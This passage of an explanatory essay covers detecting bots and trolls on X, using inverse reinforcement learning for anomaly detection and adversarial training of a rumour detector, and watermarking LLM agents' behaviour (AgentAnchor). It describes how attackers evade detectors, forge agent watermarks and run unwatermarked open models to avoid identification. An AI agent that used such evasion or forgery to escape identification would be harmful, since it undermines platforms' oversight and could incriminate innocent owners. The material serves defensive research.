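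Outsiders can't easily tell how accurate any of this is. Ngugi reports that X has removed more than 1.7 million bot accounts since January and that its crackdown has also caught genuine users. The number of removals doesn't show how many were mistakes. People who use X's programming interface also need X's written permission to publish research that tries to identify violations of its policies. This makes it harder for researchers to check X's decisions or collect labelled examples of their own.

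### Few labels and changing behaviour

Labelled examples are scarce, and they go out of date. Luceri and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the behaviour of state-backed trolls changes over time. Spammers can change faster. Fernandez reports that one operator on X changed methods 40 times in six months. Analysts could hardly label enough accounts to train a new classifier after each change.

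One alternative is to learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it, which doesn't require examples of trolls. Oh and Iyengar proposed using IRL for this in 2019. Their method infers a reward function from an actor's normal behaviour, then checks whether new behaviour is consistent with that reward.

Suppose an account usually posts in 20% of its decisions and waits in the rest, then posts in eight of its next ten. Under its usual policy, any particular sequence with eight posts and two waits is about 4,100 times less likely than one with two posts and eight waits. The account may have a new operator. Comparing an account with its own past behavior could be a good way to detect hijacked accounts, or accounts that chat about football during a warm-up period and then start campaigning. An account that has campaigned since its first day would look normal in this comparison.

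To catch that account, the platform would have to compare it with other users, many of whom are unusual but harmless. Even a real change in behaviour often has an innocent cause, such as an election or a week off work. Anomaly detection therefore has the same base-rate problem, and a platform would still need some labelled accounts to measure its false-alarm rate. The calculation in the example also needs only a table of action counts, not IRL.

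Another approach is to train a detector on attacks that haven't happened yet. In *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media* (2024), Lyu, Li and colleagues used IRL this way to strengthen a detector of rumours, not bots. The detector classifies a message using the network of users, messages and comments around it. Someone spreading a rumour can make it misclassify the message by changing that network, for example by buying followers before posting.

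Lyu and colleagues start with a small number of recorded attacks, each a sequence of changes to the network. They infer a reward function and a policy from these attacks, use the policy to generate more, and retrain the detector on the generated attacks. Attackers differ in style, so the method fits several reward functions at once and estimates which one best explains each step. Retraining on the generated attacks made the detector more robust.

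The inferred reward doesn't have to reveal what the attackers want, as long as the generated attacks are realistic. However, the experiment's recorded attacks came from attack algorithms, not from real people spreading rumours. The method still needs examples of attacks, and it may not prepare a detector for tactics unlike any of those examples.

A platform could try something similar with trolls by generating accounts that mix campaigning with ordinary replies. Schneider and colleagues recommend testing detectors against added harmless activity, reordered actions and short bursts from disposable accounts before choosing a detector. Actors who expect someone to model them can also behave in ways that make their rewards harder to infer.

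### Agents that identify themselves

Operators with nothing to hide could make their agents easier to recognise, for example by watermarking the agents' behaviour. This means slightly changing an agent's choices so that they contain a pattern only someone with a secret key can find. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AgentAnchor.

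At each step, the agent's model gives every available action a probability. The system uses the secret key to divide the actions into two groups, then makes one group slightly more likely. The owner's identification number determines which group it favours. The division changes from step to step, so the agent has no constant preference that an observer would notice. Someone with the key can later recreate the divisions and check whether the agent chose the favoured groups more often than chance would explain.

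Detecting the watermark takes a fairly long record. Suppose the watermark raises the chance of choosing from the favoured group from 50% to 60%. An agent without the watermark would still make at least 60 favoured choices in 100 steps about 3% of the time, but it would almost never make 240 in 400 steps.

A watermark could also incriminate an innocent owner if someone else learned to imitate it. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attacker who had studied 200 watermarked logs and then altered 50 logs from an agent without a watermark. Of these forgeries, 17 passed as the owner's when the key was modelled on one earlier scheme, and 9 passed when it was modelled on another. When AgentAnchor also tied the key to a new identifier for each session, only one passed, and the system attributed none of them to the owner.

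A platform couldn't check this watermark from its ordinary log, because the check requires the secret key and a record of what the agent observed, which actions were available and how likely each one was. An honest operator might supply all this to clear an account that a detector had wrongly flagged. But a hostile operator can run an open model without a watermark, and the platform can't treat a missing watermark as suspicious, because accounts run by people don't have one either.
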